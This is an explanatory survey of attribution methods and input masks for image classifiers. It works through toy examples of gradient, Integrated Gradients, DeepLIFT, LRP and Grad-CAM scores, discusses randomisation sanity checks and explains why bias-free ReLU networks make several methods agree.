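# Filtering irrelevant input features in deep networks with attribution masks and attention

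## Classifiers, attributions and masks: the basic ideas

A deep neural network that classifies photographs takes in every pixel, although its decision usually depends on a small part of the picture. Several kinds of methods try to find that part and hide the rest, so that a person can inspect it or a network can classify the picture again from the reduced input. Some use a trained network's calculations to choose what to keep. Others search for the part to keep separately for each image, train a second network to select it, or build the selection into the classifier from the start. If a network still classifies the masked picture correctly, the visible features may be the reason, but the choice of what to show can also carry information about the class. Much of the literature is about distinguishing these two explanations.

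### From pixels to class scores

A colour image is a list of numbers, three for each pixel, and each number is an input feature. A 224-by-224-pixel image has 150,528 of them. A classifier turns this list, x, into a decision in two steps. One function computes a number for each class, and a second picks the class with the largest number (Duarte, Seljak and Terao, *Machine Learning*, 2025).

In a deep network, the first function is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers h from the layer below by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of constants b, called biases, and applies a fixed nonlinear function. This is most often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the layer computes ReLU(Wh + b). Without the nonlinear step, the whole stack would be equivalent to one matrix and one list of constants. The layer adds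 its biases whatever the image contains, so a network with biases can give a high class score even to an image of zeros. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs fit the labels of many example images, and afterwards they stay fixed.

The last layer produces one score per class, written f_c(x) for class c. The softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to one by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. Scores of 2 and 0 for two classes become roughly 0.88 and 0.12. Users commonly read the results as probabilities. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics, takes f_c to be the score before softmax. The choice matters because a drop in the "landbird" score alone can raise the softmax value for "waterbird".

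The gradient of f_c measures how sensitive the class score is to each input number, meaning how fast the score changes when that number changes slightly and all others stay fixed. Finding the gradient for all the inputs takes about as much computation as running the network forwards and then backwards once.

### Attributions and masks

An attribution gives each input feature a score for how much it contributed to a given output. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe this as a test-time calculation that uses a trained network and one input, without changing the network's parameters.

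Measuring how much a feature contributed requires a point of comparison. Most methods use a baseline input x′, often all zeros, that stands for the absence of features. Many also aim at completeness, meaning that the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′). A toy example from Sarpong and Commey's survey shows how changing the baseline can change the attributions for the same network and prediction. The network computes the product of two features, both equal to 1. With the baseline (0, 0), two standard methods give each feature half the credit. With the baseline (1, 0), they give the second feature all the credit because only that feature differs from its baseline value.

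A mask is an array m of the same size as the input. The masked input is m ⊙ x + (1 − m) ⊙ x′, where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, so an entry of 1 keeps the feature and an entry of 0 replaces it with the baseline value. A hard mask contains only zeros and ones, while a soft mask can also contain values in between, which weaken features without removing them. With an all-zero baseline, the formula simplifies to m ⊙ x. Image pipelines commonly subtract the average colour of the training images first, in which case a zeroed pixel is mid-grey rather than black.

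Masks have two uses. The first is to show a reader which parts of a photograph mattered, by drawing the mask over it. A bad mask then misleads the reader but doesn't change the classification. The second is to change the network's input. In *Attribution Mask*, Lee and Chang (2021) subtract the smallest attribution from each attribution, divide by the range so that the values run from 0 to 1, multiply the image by the result and run the network again, several times if necessary. This rescaling can keep features that contributed nothing. For example, attributions of −1, 0 and 3 become mask values of 0, 0.25 and 1, so the feature with no contribution keeps a quarter of its strength, and only the feature that counted most against the class is removed.

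Many explanation methods combine display and intervention. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) identifies 26 methods that simulate removing features and score each feature by the effect. According to the paper, these methods differ in how they remove features, which model behaviour they track, and how they summarise the effects. They change the input only to produce an explanation for a reader.

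When a masked image goes back into a network, the mask becomes part of the input. If every pixel in a patch of sky has the value 1, multiplying the patch by a soft mask produces an exact copy of the mask, so a mask shaped like a gull adds a gull shape to the sky. A hard mask also leaves an outline. Any gain in accuracy after masking could therefore come from the remaining pixels, the pattern added by the mask, or both.

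### Three meanings of "irrelevant"

Suppose a network that classifies birds as waterbirds or landbirds is given a photograph of a mallard on a lake. Part of the photograph could be irrelevant for at least three different reasons, and each requires different evidence.

The network may ignore the feature. Suppose its first layer averages the red, green and blue values of each pixel. The mallard's green head then reaches the later layers only as a shade of grey, so changing its hue without changing the average cannot alter the score, even though hue might help identify the bird. Sarpong and Commey list among their axioms that a feature must have zero attribution if the function does not depend on it. A network can also be insensitive to a feature locally. A ReLU that outputs zero for this photograph does not pass on small changes in its inputs, though it might for the next photograph.

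The feature may carry no information about the label. This is a property of the data, independent of any network. The standard definitions go back to *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem* (John, Kohavi and Pfleger, 1994). In the version given in *A Unified View of Causal and Non-causal Feature Selection* (2018), a feature is irrelevant if learning its value leaves the probability of every class unchanged, whatever subset of the other features is already known. A feature is strongly relevant if nothing else can replace it, and weakly relevant if it is informative but redundant. Most pixels on the mallard's flank are presumably weakly relevant, since their neighbours are nearly the same colour.

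The clause about subsets matters because a feature can have no statistical link to the label and still improve the prediction. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example with a label Y, an unrelated nuisance X₂, and a second feature X₁ = Y − X₂. X₂ alone is useless for predicting Y, but adding it to X₁ recovers Y exactly. Statisticians call X₂ a suppressor variable, and Haufe and colleagues name lighting and weather as likely cases in photographs. The brightness of the mallard's plumage depends on its pigment and on the light that day. The light is unrelated to the species, but a network that can estimate it from the sky can correct for it. The sky is therefore relevant under the 1994 definitions, because it helps once the plumage is known, but not under the test that Haufe and colleagues propose, which requires a statistical association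 between the single feature and the label. They object that popular attribution methods give suppressors non-zero scores, which readers then take as evidence of a link with the label. For someone who only wants the network to go on working after masking, such a score is not a fault, because masking the sky would also remove the correction.

Finally, the feature may predict the label only through a misleading correlation, usually called a spurious one. The lake is a likely example. Researchers study this case with Waterbirds, an artificial dataset made by pasting birds cut from one collection of photographs onto backgrounds from another. *Just Train Twice* (2021) reports that 95% of the waterbirds in the training images have water behind them and 95% of the landbirds have land, while in the test images each kind of bird is split evenly between the two backgrounds. The rule "water means waterbird"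 is therefore right for 95% of the training images but only half of the test images. Under the 1994 definitions, applied to the training data, the lake is relevant, and it counts as irrelevant only if we take the task to be about the bird.

An attribution method uses only a trained network and an image, so at best it can detect what the network ignores. It can't determine whether a feature is informative, which depends on the distribution of the data, or whether a correlation is misleading, which depends on where people will use the network and what they want from it. If a network has learned to rely on lakes, a correct attribution gives the lake a high score, and a mask made from that attribution keeps the lake visible. Lee and Chang say they aim to filter out the parts of the input that are unrelated to the target label. They do this with the gradient, which measures the network's sensitivity,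 so they need an argument that connects sensitivity to relevance to the label.

### Explaining afterwards and selecting from within

All the methods so far explain a network that has already been trained. The alternative is to make selection part of the model, so that it must select features before it classifies. The usual design has a selector, which chooses the features to keep, and a predictor, which classifies from those features. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2025), in *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations*, build an image classifier this way and train both stages together. The first stage processes the whole photograph and produces a hard mask, and the second stage receives only the regions inside it. They use two stages because context helps the model find a bird (a small dark shape on water is worth a closer look) but can mislead it when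 it classifies the bird.

A single network can also do both jobs. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (2025), the network processes each input twice, the second time with only the features it selected left intact, and training penalises differences between the two predictions.

A model that masks its own input before predicting provides a guarantee that a post-hoc explanation lacks. If the mask is hard, pixels outside it can affect the predictor only through the selector's choice of mask. This is a large exception, because the selector processes the whole image. Aniraj and colleagues point out that a selector trained only to help classification may fail to distinguish spurious features from causal ones, or may encode the class in the pattern of the mask. The predictor would then use that pattern to identify the class, while a person looking at the mask would think it showed the evidence for the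 prediction. Post-hoc explanations have a different weakness. They often test a network on partly blanked images unlike those it was trained on, so its errors may be due to the blanks themselves.

### Enough for the decision, or everything that went into it

A set of features is sufficient if those features alone give the same prediction. In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) make this exact with a threshold τ that the model's output must reach for the decision to stand. A sufficient input subset is a smallest possible set of features S for which the output still reaches τ when all other features are replaced with average values. Trying every subset is impractical, so they approximate. They repeatedly mask the feature whose loss lowers the output least until every feature is masked, then restore features in reverse order until the output reaches τ again. They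 then search the remaining features for another subset, and stop when those features alone no longer bring the output to τ.

They need the repetition because a decision can have more than one sufficient basis. Suppose the network scores the mallard's bill and its webbed feet separately and outputs the larger score, and both scores pass the threshold. Either feature is sufficient for the decision, but neither is necessary, because hiding one would leave the decision unchanged. A method that stops after finding the bill omits the feet, although the network computed both scores. *The Struggles of Feature-Based Explanations* (2020) notes that many methods of this type are designed to return just one subset.

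Even taken together, the sufficient subsets may not include everything the network used. Carter and colleagues show that, for models that apply an increasing function to a weighted sum of the features, features that lowered the output never appear in a sufficient subset. If a branch at the edge of the lake lowered the waterbird score, a search for sufficient evidence will leave it out even though it influenced the result.

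A set of pixels that is sufficient for a decision can also stop being sufficient when we add more pixels from the same photograph. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, give an example in which a standard network classifies a set of pixels as a ladybug, the same set plus a handful of others as a young newt, and the full photograph as a ladybug again. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) uses a stricter definition that excludes such cases by requiring the prediction to stay close to the original for the chosen set and for every larger set that contains it.

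Whether the kept features are sufficient also depends on what replaces the masked ones. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* distinguishes sufficiency when the replacements are a fixed baseline, random values drawn from a distribution, or the worst values within some distance of the original. For example, a bird's bill might be enough for the classifier on a grey background but not on a forest. Accuracy after masking tests sufficiency for only one kind of replacement, and it can be high even if the network used much more of the image when given all of it.

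### Attention

Some networks use attention, which means they compute weights over their own inputs or intermediate features as part of making a prediction. In its common form, the network calculates a score for each location from the image, applies a softmax to the scores, and uses the resulting weights to average the information from all locations. The weights act as a soft mask that differs from image to image. Because they are easy to inspect, it is tempting to read them as an explanation of the prediction.

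There are two problems with that reading. First, softmax never returns exactly zero for a finite score, so every location keeps some influence. Second, it matters whether the weights are applied to the image or to features computed from it. Aniraj and colleagues distinguish early masking, which restricts the image before the classifying network processes it, from late masking, which weights features that a network has already computed from the whole image. Each of those features has a nominal position in the image but may contain information from far outside it. *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) extends this point to the parts of a single object. A late mask that covers only a mallard's head can still pass on information about its wings.

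## How saliency and relevance methods score features

An attribution mask depends on the scores behind it, and the standard methods give different scores even for a network small enough to work through by hand. Take two inputs, a and b, and two hidden units:

y = ReLU(2a − b) + ReLU(b − 1)

At a = 2 and b = 3, the first unit outputs 1 and the second outputs 2, so y = 3. The −1 in the second unit is a bias. An attribution method has to divide the 3 between a and b.

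The most direct way to score an input is to set it to zero and run the network again. Setting a to zero lowers the output from 3 to 2, and setting b to zero raises it to 4, so a scores 1 and b scores −1. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) call this method Occlusion-1 in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. The two scores add up to 0 rather than 3 because the first unit responds to a and b in combination. The method also needs a separate run for every feature, which means many runs for a photograph. Most alternatives work backwards through the network from the class score and produce all the feature scores in one or a few passes.

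### The gradient and Gradient × Input

The oldest of these methods uses the gradient, ∂f_c/∂x_i. A saliency map shows its absolute value at each pixel, usually summed over the three colour channels. In the example both units are on, so y changes twice as fast as a. Raising b lowers the first unit and raises the second by the same amount, so the two effects cancel and the gradient is (2, 0).

The gradient measures sensitivity, which can differ considerably from contribution. Ancona and colleagues imagine an investor whose capital in ten years will be 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts put into two investments. The gradient, (1.05, 10), shows that adding money to the second investment would help most. But if the investor has put 10,000 into the first and 100 into the second, the first will contribute 10,500 and the second only 1,000. They call the gradient a local attribution and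 the contributions a global one.

Gradient × Input gives the global kind of answer by multiplying each gradient by the value of its feature:

R_i = x_i · ∂f_c/∂x_i

In the example, Gradient × Input gives scores of (4, 0), which add up to 4 although the output is 3. The difference comes from the bias. With both units on, the network computes 2a − b + b − 1, or 2a − 1, and the −1 doesn't depend on either input. A ReLU network without biases has no such constant term, so Gradient × Input satisfies completeness there. This is one reason Lee and Chang remove the biases before making their masks.

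Gradients also fail under saturation, when the output has stopped rising as the input increases. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2, the gradient and Gradient × Input are both zero, even though x is the only input and has raised the output from 0 to 1. This violates a requirement the paper calls sensitivity: if an input and its baseline differ in one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must get a non-zero score.

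### Averaging the gradient along a path

Sundararajan and colleagues' solution, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient over all the points on a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x:

R_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

In the example, the line from (0, 0) to (2, 3) passes through the points (2α, 3α). The first unit receives 4α − 3α = α, so it is active along the whole line. The second receives 3α − 1, so it is inactive for the first third. The gradient for a is 2 throughout, so a scores 2 × 2 = 4. The gradient for b is −1 over the first third and 0 afterwards, an average of −1/3, so b scores 3 × (−1/3) = −1. The two scores add up to 3, the difference between the output and the baseline output of zero.

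This works for any network that is differentiable almost everywhere, because the changes along a path must add up to the total change. In the saturated example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line, so x gets its full score of 1. The drawback is the amount of computation, which Sundararajan and colleagues put at 20 to 300 gradient calculations per input.

Completeness doesn't determine the scores, however, because any path from the baseline to the input satisfies it. Sundararajan and colleagues justify the straight line by symmetry, since no other single path always gives equal scores to two features that play the same role and have the same values. But symmetry doesn't settle the choice if we also allow averages over several paths. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁. The Shapley method from economics, which averages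 over every order of adding the features, gives each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one of these answers seems somewhat subjective.

### Passing the score back layer by layer

DeepLIFT also compares the input with a baseline, but it does so at every unit. It records what each unit receives and outputs for the input (z and g(z), where g is the nonlinear function) and for the baseline (z̄ and g(z̄)). In its "Rescale" form, the backward pass then replaces the slope of g with the ratio

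(g(z) − g(z̄)) / (z − z̄)

and multiplies the result at the input layer by x − x′. In the example, the first unit's input and output both go from 0 to 1, a ratio of 1. The second unit's input goes from −1 to 2 and its output from 0 to 2, a ratio of 2/3. The modified gradient for b is −1 + 2/3 = −1/3, and DeepLIFT arrives at (4, −1), the same as Integrated Gradients, in a single backward pass.

Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT approximated Integrated Gradients well in most of their tests, but it can lose completeness in networks that multiply two signals together. In their example, ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂), the output is 2 at x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1. DeepLIFT gives 2 to each feature, for a total of 4. Integrated Gradients gives 4/3 to x₁ and 2/3 to x₂, which sum to the output.

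Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) starts with the class score, which it calls relevance, and divides it among the units of the layer below in proportion to what each one sent upwards. If unit i sends z_ij = w_ij·h_i to unit j, and unit j receives z_j in total, including its bias, the epsilon rule is

R_i = Σ_j [z_ij / (z_j + ε·sign(z_j))] · R_j

where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. In the example the two hidden units start with relevance 1 and 2. The first received 4 from a and −3 from b, a total of 1, so it passes back 4 and −3. The second received 3 from b and −1 from the bias, so it passes back 3 to b and leaves −1 with the bias. The inputs end up with (4, 0), exactly as with Gradient × Input.

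Ancona and colleagues prove that gradient × input and the epsilon rule of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) give the same scores in every network whose only nonlinear functions are ReLUs. LRP in effect replaces the slope of each nonlinear function with g(z)/z, where g(z) is the function's output for input z. For a ReLU, this ratio equals the slope, which is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. A sigmoid outputs about 0.5 near zero, so its ratio at z = 0.01 is roughly 50. In their tests with such functions, the epsilon rule concentrated the scores on a few features and failed to produce meaningful maps.

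A widely used variant, the z⁺ rule, counts only positive contributions:

R_i = Σ_j [z_ij⁺ / Σ_k z_kj⁺] · R_j

Here z_ij⁺ is z_ij if that is positive and zero otherwise. The first unit now returns its whole relevance of 1 to a, because b's contribution was negative. The second returns its 2 to b. The scores are (1, 2), which add up to 3 as they should. But the rule assigns b two thirds of the relevance even though the output would be higher without b.

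### Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM

Guided Backpropagation differs from ordinary backpropagation only at ReLUs. Ordinary backpropagation stops a signal wherever the unit was off, and Guided Backpropagation also stops it wherever the signal is negative, so a signal r passes through a unit with output h only if h > 0 and r > 0. According to *Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial, removing negative contributions may reduce noise. In the example, both units raise y, so the result is the ordinary gradient, (2, 0). If the network subtracted the second unit, the gradient would be (2, −2), but Guided Backpropagation would drop that unit and give (2, −1).

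Grad-CAM, which *Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced, doesn't go back as far as the pixels. It is designed for convolutional networks, whose layers apply the same small filters at every position in the image. Each filter produces a coarse picture, called a feature map, of where its pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the feature maps Aᵏ of the last convolutional layer and weights each one by the average gradient of the class score over its positions:

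α_k = average over i, j of ∂f_c/∂Aᵏ_ij, and map = ReLU(Σ_k α_k Aᵏ)

In ResNet-50, a common image classifier, these maps have only 7 × 7 positions, so each position corresponds to a square of 32 × 32 pixels in a 224-pixel photograph. Guided Grad-CAM restores fine detail by multiplying the enlarged map by the Guided Backpropagation map. Grad-CAM doesn't satisfy completeness because it averages gradients and discards negative totals. Grad-CAM also doesn't apply to the two-input example, which has no feature maps.

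| Method | Scores for (a, b) | Sum | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (2, 0) | 2 | No |
| Gradient × Input | (4, 0) | 4 | In ReLU networks without biases |
| Guided Backpropagation | (2, 0) | 2 | No |
| Integrated Gradients | (4, −1) | 3 | Yes |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | (4, −1) | 3 | Yes, unless the network multiplies signals |
| LRP, epsilon rule | (4, 0) | 4 | Without biases, if ε is negligible |
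| LRP, z⁺ rule | (1, 2) | 3 | If no bias takes a share |

The scores (4, −1) and (1, 2) both sum to the output of 3, but they produce opposite masks when rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The first mask keeps a and removes b, which raises the output to 4. The second removes a and keeps b, which lowers the output to 2.

### Why saliency maps look noisy

The saliency map of a photograph usually looks speckled, with bright dots on the background as well as the main object. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (Kim, Seo et al., 2019) describes three earlier explanations. The first is that the speckle might be accurate, because the network really does depend on scattered pixels. The second is that kinks in ReLU functions might make the gradient jump when the image changes slightly, so its value at one point is a poor guide to the values nearby. SmoothGrad tries to solve this by averaging the maps of many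 copies of the image with random noise added. The third is that saturation might give important pixels small gradients, a problem that Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT address.

Kim and colleagues propose instead that the cause is irrelevant features passing forward through the network. A pixel can have a non-zero gradient only if a chain of active units connects it to the class score. If the background keeps activating units in every layer, it will appear in the saliency map even when it hardly affects the decision.

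They tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They replaced the top left corner of every training image with a 10 × 10 patch of random pixels and trained a network on these images. Its test accuracy barely changed, but its saliency maps were non-zero on the patch, which was useless for the task. In a second experiment, they outlined the object in 100 correctly classified images and switched off units in the middle layers, either those at the object's position or those in the background. Switching off the object units reduced the correct class's lead much more than switching off the background units. Yet in the feature maps they inspected by eye, the network seemed to keep background and object features about equally often. They left measuring this to later work.

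Kim and colleagues conclude from the patch experiment that saliency maps can be untruthful, but this doesn't quite follow. They hypothesize that the network passes irrelevant features on, and if it does, a non-zero gradient for those features could correctly describe its behavior. The more useful result for masking is that a network may not ignore a feature even when it is worthless in the training data, so a mask made from the gradient can keep that feature.

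Their remedy, Rectified Gradient or RectGrad, removes weak signals at every layer of the backward pass. At each ReLU it multiplies the unit's output h by the gradient r arriving from above, and lets r through only if the product exceeds a threshold τ:

r ← r if h·r > τ, otherwise 0

RectGrad sets the threshold τ separately for each layer, typically at the 98th percentile of the products of activation and backpropagated gradient. It then multiplies the final backpropagated result by the input and discards negative values. With τ = 0, RectGrad is the same as Guided Backpropagation times the input, with negative values discarded.

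Kim and colleagues filter at every layer because filtering only the final map was too late. In a large photograph classifier, the backward pass had already multiplied small background gradients near the output until they were as conspicuous as the object. DeepLIFT and a version of RectGrad gave the random patch low scores, while the other methods gave it a substantial share of the attribution. RectGrad also did best in their retraining tests. But it filters only the explanation, and the network still processes the background, so a clean map is no evidence that the background didn't affect the output.

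### Testing whether a map depends on the network

A saliency map's appearance is a poor guide to how well it explains the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared several saliency methods with an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network, and some of the results were strikingly similar.

One proposed test of a saliency map replaces the network's trained weights with random ones. If the map stays the same after the network has lost what it learned, the map can't be explaining what the network learned. One version of the test starts with the layer nearest the output and works down until the whole network is random. Another randomises one layer at a time. The largest network tested, Inception v3, was trained on the photograph collection ImageNet and randomised in 17 steps.

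The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed the test because their scores changed substantially as the network's layers were randomized from the top down. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM barely changed. The results for Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients were mixed. A bird's outline remained visible after several steps, but the signs of the scores stopped correlating with the original signs almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Adebayo and colleagues trace the outline to the multiplication by the input. When they multiplied an image by random numbers instead of a gradient, the image's structure still dominated the result. A mask made from such scores can therefore show the object even if the network has learned nothing about it.

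In a similar check on the data, networks were trained on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of the labels. For handwritten digits, Guided Backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit, even though the labels were now unrelated to its shape.

*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) found that the problem affected more methods. It also found a bug in the earlier code that had kept the Guided Backpropagation maps identical when the early layers were randomised. Even without the bug, randomising only the last layer left the maps unchanged. LRP with the z⁺ rule, several related methods and RectGrad also failed. Of the tested methods that alter the backward pass, only DeepLIFT passed.

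Maps made with the z⁺ rule barely depend on the chosen class, and the reason can be proved. At each layer, the rule multiplies the relevance by a matrix without negative entries. For example, if each of two units passes three quarters of its relevance to the unit directly below it and one quarter to the other, relevance that starts entirely with the first class becomes (0.75, 0.25) one layer down, and relevance that starts with the second becomes (0.25, 0.75). After five such layers the two results are about (0.52, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.52), and after ten they agree to within about a thousandth. Under mild conditions, the product of many such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which sends every starting vector in the same direction. Maps are normalised before display, so the choice of class then makes no visible difference.

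The effect is large in real networks. For a photograph containing a cat and a dog, the z⁺ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles Spaniel" in the network VGG-16 were nearly identical. Sixt and colleagues also passed pairs of random vectors backward from the top layer and measured their alignment near the input. For every method except DeepLIFT and the basic LRP rule that matches Gradient × Input, the vectors became almost parallel in at least some networks, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 or more. DeepLIFT avoids this because its positive and negative scores affect each other as they pass backward through the network, and it failed too when the researchers removed that interaction.

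Guided Backpropagation doesn't multiply by non-negative matrices, so it must fail for another reason. Earlier theory, cited by Kim and colleagues, shows that it partly reconstructs the image. Kim and colleagues argued that RectGrad escapes this result. As support, they altered images imperceptibly to change the predicted class and found that the RectGrad maps changed too. But altering an image changes units throughout the network, and a map could change for that reason alone. Sixt and colleagues' test is stricter because randomising the last layer leaves the image and every earlier unit unchanged.

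### Objections to the randomisation test

Some methods that fail the randomisation test are good at finding the parts of an image that influence a network's output. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) tested this by blurring the regions that each method scored highly. Guided Backpropagation and several forms of LRP identified influential regions much better than the gradient, Gradient × Input or Integrated Gradients, even though those three had done better on the randomisation test.

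They give two reasons for the conflict. First, the test favours noisy maps. The usual measure of similarity depends on how two maps vary together, so a map of random numbers gets an almost perfect result. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which gives them an advantage. Second, randomising the top layers changes less than expected. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, for example, no random layer above them can make it relevant, and a faithful map should leave it blank before and after randomisation. Some networks, such as ResNet-34, also have connections that carry signals around a layer. In ResNet-34, the class scores before and after randomising a layer remained clearly correlated.

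Whether a method passes a sanity check also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation both passed on these images, because they highlighted the right object and gave visibly different maps for a random network.

These objections are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their maps change. They don't explain the cat and dog maps, because those came from an intact network and only the target class changed. A z⁺ map can accurately show which parts of the picture the network responds to without showing why it chose one class over another. A mask made from it would be nearly the same for every target class.

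Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) offer a single explanation for Guided Backpropagation, RectGrad and LRP in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*. All three methods discard negative terms during backpropagation, leaving a sum of the weights of active units. A unit is active when its weights point in roughly the same direction as the input. They prove that in a random network with one sufficiently wide hidden layer, this sum is approximately the input. A trained network loses some of this information, first colour and later background, which leaves the edges of the object. On this view, the map is a filtered copy of the input rather than a set of feature scores, and a network with random weights still produces that copy.

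To distinguish this account from Sixt and colleagues', they deleted most of the weights in the top layers instead of randomising them, and the maps lost much of their content. They take this as evidence that the maps do not ignore every change to the top layers. The evidence is weaker for the z⁺ rule, because Sixt and colleagues' theorem excludes some matrices with many zeros, and deleting nearly all the weights may well produce such matrices.

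Zheng and colleagues rescaled a Guided Backpropagation map to the range of the original image, gave it to the network in place of the image, and compared the evidence for the class from the two inputs. On CIFAR-10 the results fell into two groups, and the original classification was more often correct in the group where the map supported the decision about as well as the image had. This suggests that the map contains information the network can use, so a mask made from it could affect the classification through its own pattern, like the gull-shaped mask on the sky.

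### The methods in 2025 and 2026

Most of these experiments used convolutional networks. Many current image classifiers are vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches, represent each patch as a list of numbers called a token, and use attention to exchange information between tokens. Several of the methods above make assumptions that don't hold for these models.

Grad-CAM normally uses a network's last convolutional layer, which a transformer doesn't have. A user therefore has to decide which internal features to use, what to do with tokens that don't correspond to a patch, and how to turn the rest back into an image. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, examined 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a similar method to these models. They found that authors often treat the adaptation as trivial, and warn that a map can be hard to reproduce when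 a paper omits these choices. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark of 13 methods, finds that newer transformer designs break the structural assumptions behind each family of methods. In *HiLRP* (2026), which compares 14 methods on 10 architectures, no earlier method was reliable for every family of vision transformer.

LRP needs new rules for transformers because attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, much like the product that DeepLIFT could not handle. AttnLRP is a set of such rules designed to keep the total relevance constant from layer to layer. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses AttnLRP to score tokens in language models that also process images, while the model is running, to reduce false statements. To avoid the need for separate code for each architecture, *Always Keep Your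 Promises* (2025) runs LRP on the record of operations that software already keeps for computing gradients.

Work on Integrated Gradients has concentrated on the path from baseline to image. A straight path introduces an object's outline and its finest texture at the same rate, and Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, argue that the texture produces erratic gradients early on. They split the difference between image and baseline into components and add the largest first. Their method preserves completeness, as any path does, and produces less speckled maps, but they note that choosing the path this way doesn't guarantee faithfulness. *Distilled Gradient Aggregation* uses masks to filter the features, removing weak and extremely strong contributors in a series of steps and combining the attributions from each step.

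The methods still disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They trace much of the disagreement to choices that papers often leave unstated, such as the baseline, the path and the rule for passing relevance back, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) treats gradient and activation maps as quick tools for inspecting and debugging a model. It recommends finding out what the model relies on by changing the input and running the model again, or by searching for the subset of the image that supports the decision.

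## Networks without bias terms

Some of this disagreement comes from the bias terms in a network's layers. In ReLU networks without them, such as those Lee and Chang use, Gradient × Input, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline all give the same scores.

### Why a ReLU network is locally linear

For any one photograph, each ReLU is either on or off, so ReLU(s) = a·s, with a equal to 1 or 0. If we place these ones and zeros on the diagonal of a matrix A₁, a network with one hidden layer and a plain output layer computes

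f(x) = W₂A₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = W₂A₁W₁x + (W₂A₁b₁ + b₂)

The first term is a single matrix times the image, and the bracket contains only biases and the weights that carry them upwards. More layers add more factors and more bias terms, but the form stays the same:

f(x) = Wx + d

W and d change when a unit switches on or off. Small changes to the image normally don't switch any units, so the row of W for class c is the gradient of f_c.

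Max pooling and batch normalisation also fit this form. Max pooling keeps the largest of several neighbouring values, which for a given image is the same as multiplying by a matrix that picks out one entry. Batch normalisation keeps the values in a layer on a similar scale. After training, it computes γ(s − μ)/σ + β, where μ and σ are a stored mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are learned. This multiplies s by γ/σ and adds β − γμ/σ, which acts as a bias even in a layer that has no bias parameter. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, report that such implicit biases are often much larger than the explicit ones.

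Every term in d contains a bias or one of these offsets. If all the biases and offsets are zero, d = 0 and f(x) = Wx, so Gradient × Input satisfies completeness.

### Why the three methods agree

Without its bias, the two-input example becomes

y = ReLU(2a − b) + ReLU(b)

At a = 2 and b = 3, the units output 1 and 3, so y = 4. The gradient is still (2, 0), so Gradient × Input gives (4, 0). Along the straight line from zero, the units receive α and 3α, so both stay on and Integrated Gradients averages a constant gradient. For DeepLIFT, both units have a ratio of 1, so its backward pass uses the ordinary gradient. Both methods therefore also give (4, 0), which now adds up to the output.

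Integrated Gradients from zero also equals Gradient × Input in any ReLU network without bias terms. Multiplying the image by a positive α multiplies every unit's input by α, so no unit switches on or off between zero and the full image, and the gradient stays constant. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, prove a more general result: if f(αx) = αᵏf(x) for positive α, with k at least 1, Integrated Gradients from zero equals Gradient × Input divided by k. They also compared the two methods on three networks trained on ImageNet. The scores differed by 79% to 98% on average with biases, and by at most 1.2% without them. The small difference remains because Integrated Gradients is usually calculated approximately.

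Removing bias terms was meant to make attribution faster. Some training procedures penalise a network for relying on unwanted features, which requires computing attributions at every training step. Integrated Gradients needed about 128 gradient calculations to converge in the reported experiments, while a network without bias terms needs one.

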